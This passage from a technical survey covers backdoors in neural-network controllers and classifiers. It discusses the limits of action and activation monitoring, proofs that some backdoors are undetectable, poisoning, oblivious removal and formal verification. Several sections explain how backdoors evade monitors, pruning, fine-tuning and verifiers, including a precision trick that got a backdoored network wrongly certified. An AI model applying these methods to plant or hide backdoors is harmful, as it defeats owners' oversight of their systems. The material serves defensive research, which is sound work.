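Watching neurons doesn't always give an earlier warning than watching actions. The ring-road controller calculates its activations and its command in the same step, from the same sensor readings, so a program monitoring either one could intercept the command before it reaches the motor. Watching neurons can give extra time if the agent sees the trigger well before it misbehaves. In Colorful Memory, the agent takes the wrong turning after it has passed the coloured walls and can no longer see the trigger. Its network has to retain the information until then, so a monitor could in principle find it in the activations while every action still looks normal.

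Action monitoring has a further weakness when the harmful action is common. BehaviorGuard compares the current probabilities with averages over all clean operation, not with what the agent normally does in the same situation. On the ring road, the backdoored car crashed by accelerating gently, which it also does thousands of times in ordinary traffic, so its drift score might well have stayed low. Comparing the agent's action with a conventional controller's command would avoid this problem.

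Another, more basic obstacle to using BehaviorGuard on a car is that its formula needs a fixed list of actions, but a speed controller can command any acceleration within a range. Yu and colleagues describe their competitive games as continuous-action tasks but also list continuous-action policies as future work, and these two statements seem to conflict.

Plan2Cleanse provides clearer evidence on continuous control, since its ants and humanoids move their joints by continuous amounts. TrojAI's wheeled robot also takes continuous commands. All these tests were run in simulation.

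The ring-road car would be a good next test for Plan2Cleanse. The driver in front controls only acceleration, so the defender would have far fewer possible moves to search than with a humanoid opponent. The defender would have to exclude crashes that no controller could avoid, for instance by replaying each dangerous sequence against a conventional controller. If that controller brakes in time and the network doesn't, the network has a dangerous fault, whether or not somebody planted it.

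## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

If a search finds no trigger, the model may be clean, or the search may have missed a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical test can determine which is the case.

In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company dishonestly keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the program approves it.

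### What "undetectable" means

A test, in this setting, is any program that examines a model and decides whether to flag it. Its advantage is

advantage = | P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags an honest model) |

A test's advantage is the difference between the fraction of backdoored models it flags and the fraction of honest models it flags. A test that flags 60% of each has an advantage of zero and is useless, while a perfect test has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible input is not efficient, because the number of inputs doubles with each additional bit.

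The result comes in several versions, which differ in what the tester can see.

| What the tester has | Models covered | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
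| The same | Random networks with one hidden layer that replaces negative sums with zero | The planted clique problem is hard |

Most modern cryptography needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a regular, many-dimensional grid of points. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

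The query-only version covers far more models. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, so a trigger search that uses only the model's answers has practically no chance of success. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from somebody who can open the model file. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that inspecting the weights would easily reveal it, much like the second network added to the shop robot's controller. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers. Its main drawback is that it requires a lot of computation.

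The version with visible weights matters more for pruning and activation monitoring. It covers only networks whose first layer has random weights and in which only the output layer is trained. Few plants or vehicles are likely to use such a network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's, so the key gives the attacker little advantage.

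### Results for deeper networks

Researchers have since tried to extend the proof to networks that people use in practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents a working implementation of the cosine version, but the network still has only one hidden layer.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some deep networks can carry a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot detect. The network's first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. A dishonest trainer then knows how to change an input a lot while barely changing the output. In a plant's alarm, this could make a serious fault look like normal operation. The tester can't tell the backdoored network from an honest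 one because honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs that give nearly the same output.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, including some for German traffic signs. Three existing detection methods, one of them Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 against its backdoor. But the proof compares the backdoored network with an honest one with random noise added to its weights, and Eggen and colleagues object that such a network doesn't occur naturally. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knows what accuracy to expect could notice the larger losses.

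Eggen and colleagues planted similar backdoors in two modern types of image classifier. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but have not proved it. Fine-pruning and four other defences failed to remove the backdoors without making the networks unusable.

### What follows for pruning and activation monitoring

The theorem applies to any efficient test, including a program that records a network's activations on clean inputs and looks for signs of a backdoor. Nobody can guarantee that such a program will catch every backdoor, however well it is designed. Goldwasser and colleagues say that spectral signatures must also fail against their backdoors.

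Pruning is meant to remove backdoors, but it relies on the same measurements as the tests that detect them. If backdoored networks had noticeably more dormant neurons than honestly trained ones, a defender could detect the backdoor by counting those neurons. So if a backdoor is undetectable, the defender can't use activations on clean inputs to identify which neurons to remove. The theorem doesn't rule out that pruning might still destroy the backdoor by chance.

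Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can convert a backdoored network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that fine-tuning does not change at all. The lack of any change might make an owner suspicious.

A run-time monitor differs from a check of the network alone because it also sees the triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because the 2022 theorem does not settle it. They proved that a defender can flag triggered inputs if the network's function belongs to a class that a program can learn efficiently. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence works for every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. So the grid-world detector's 92% is possible, but nobody can guarantee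 a similar rate for all networks.

These limits probably matter less for a controller with few inputs. Lattice problems are hard only in many dimensions, and the ring-road car's network receives four numbers. A network that processes camera images has thousands of inputs, which leaves much more room to hide a secret. The proofs also concern classifiers, so they apply more directly to an intrusion detector than to a program that outputs an acceleration.

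### Poisoned training data is a different case

The theorem applies to a trainer who controls how the model is made. It does not show that someone who can only insert altered records into a dataset could plant an undetectable backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues considered this unlikely.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related point. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data, then the training program has learned V from examples. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or clean, can run the same program and obtain a copy of the rule. The copy's error is at most

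max(ε_0, ε_1)

where ε_0 is the share of clean inputs that set off the backdoor and ε_1 the share of triggered inputs that don't. If the backdoor responds to 2% of clean inputs and misses 5% of triggered ones, the copy is wrong at most 5% of the time. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models recognised it in new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

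This is weaker than a proof that defenders can detect poisoning, because the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, and an owner who has never seen the backdoor activate has none. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of text strings that all had to be present. An existing trigger search found good enough examples for up to eight strings, but with three or more strings the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed.

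In practice, the theorem matters when the attacker may have trained the model, as when someone buys a finished one. People who use their own software to train a model on doubtful data do not face the same barrier. Høyheim and colleagues found and removed poisoned backdoors in their small intrusion detector. The detection methods that failed on the ring road may simply have been the wrong ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

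Two of the researchers who proved the theorem later worked on a way to remove backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

The method queries the model at random points and works out the answer to the original input from the results, so it never relies on the model's answer to an input that the attacker may have chosen. Most of the random queries return correct answers, because a backdoored model is still right on most inputs.

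Take a controller that should open a valve by 10x + 5 percent, where *x* is the level in a tank, between 0 and 8 metres. A backdoor makes it close the valve completely at levels between 5.9 and 6.1 metres. The level is now x* = 6, and the right opening is 65%. The defender picks two random levels *x* and *x′*, asks the controller *f* about both, and extends a straight line through the answers:

estimate = f(x) + (f(x′) − f(x)) · (x* − x) / (x′ − x)

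| Levels queried | Controller's answers | Estimate for 6 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 25% and 45% | 65% |
| 1 and 5 | 15% and 55% | 65% |
| 3 and 5.95 | 35% and 0% | −0.6% |
| 0.5 and 3.5 | 10% and 40% | 65% |
| 7 and 7.5 | 75% and 80% | 65% |

The third pair included a level that sets off the backdoor, but the median of the five estimates is still 65%. The backdoor affects 2.5% of levels, so a random pair includes one of them at most 5% of the time. The chance that three or more of five pairs do so is about 0.1%, and with 15 pairs the chance of a wrong majority is below one in five million.

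The method requires a model that is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of correctly labelled samples. It also requires the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern, here a function close to linear, with inputs spread evenly over a known region. The defender has to assume this second condition holds, but needs no assumption about the trigger, unlike with the projection by Bharti and colleagues. Under these conditions, the corrected answer is almost certain to lie within a chosen distance δ of a fixed clean function's output for every input, including the attacker's.

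The guarantee requires a very accurate model, because extending a line magnifies small errors. With *n* inputs, the model's error on most inputs must be no more than δ / (20n). The shop robot's controller has five inputs, so keeping its wheel speeds within 0.1 radians per second would require a network accurate to 0.001 on most inputs. A refined version magnifies errors somewhat less if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Errors grow more for curved functions, roughly like (n·d²)^d for polynomials of degree *d*, which is 400 for five inputs and degree 2.

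Goldwasser and colleagues also cover some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees whose inputs are random bits. For these functions, the method produces a complete clean model that is practically independent of the attacker's model.

All these versions need only the model's answers, so they would work on a sealed device. But a real plant spends most of its time in a few operating states, so its inputs are far from evenly spread, and a car's correct response to a shrinking gap is not linear. Small controllers may not need these methods, because an engineer who knows that the correct function is linear in five inputs can determine it from six suitable exact measurements and discard the suspect network. The saving over training a new network matters only when there are many inputs. The paper is purely theoretical, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence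 that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### Proving that a trigger is absent

Formal verification aims to prove a statement about a network for all inputs in a range, instead of testing examples. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) uses it to show that no patch of a given size makes an image classifier output a chosen label at more than a given success rate. The patch may have any content and position, but it must be the same for every picture.

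Their program picks a few pictures at random and tries to prove that no single patch works on all of them. A patch with a 90% success rate would work on all of five random pictures with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a patch existed, the program could therefore prove that no patch works on all five pictures for at most about 41% of such sets. If the share is clearly higher, no such patch exists, though this conclusion is statistical, with error limits of 1% in their example.

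That example was a network for handwritten digits with three hidden layers of ten neurons, or about 8,200 weights and biases. The method needed 95 sets of pictures to clear the digit 0 and 188 to clear the digit 2. It cleared most of the untampered networks it was tested on, but found working patches in some. It does not cover triggers that change from picture to picture. *VPN* (2022) expresses a similar check in a form that standard verification programs can solve.

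Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that checking a network for a backdoor is harder than ordinary robustness checking. A robustness check tests whether any small change to an input alters the answer. A backdoor check must determine whether some trigger works on all inputs, which nests one search inside another. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no program can replace the outer search with a manageable number of robustness checks. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Neither this result nor the 2022 theorem implies the other.

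Verification seems feasible for small controllers. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), verification programs fail beyond roughly 10 million parameters. The shop robot's network has about 100,000, and the ring-road car's has about 67,000 if it takes four inputs. But these studies did not test controllers, and a controller has no patch to search for.

An engineer could instead verify the behaviour that matters. For the ring-road car, the engineer might check that the network brakes hard enough whenever the gap and the speeds would otherwise lead to a collision. This takes only one search and no guess about the trigger. The crash backdoor would fail this check, and the program could report the traffic state in which it fails. The check would miss the traffic-jam backdoor, which makes the car brake unnecessarily, so the engineer would have to add a limit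 on braking when the road is clear.

A proof applies to the verification program's version of the network, which may differ from the version on the device. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that differences in numerical precision can hide a backdoor. In one test, a verification program wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy for a backdoored network. The software that converts a network for a particular chip can also introduce a backdoor after the proof, so an operator would need to verify the converted version using the device's arithmetic.
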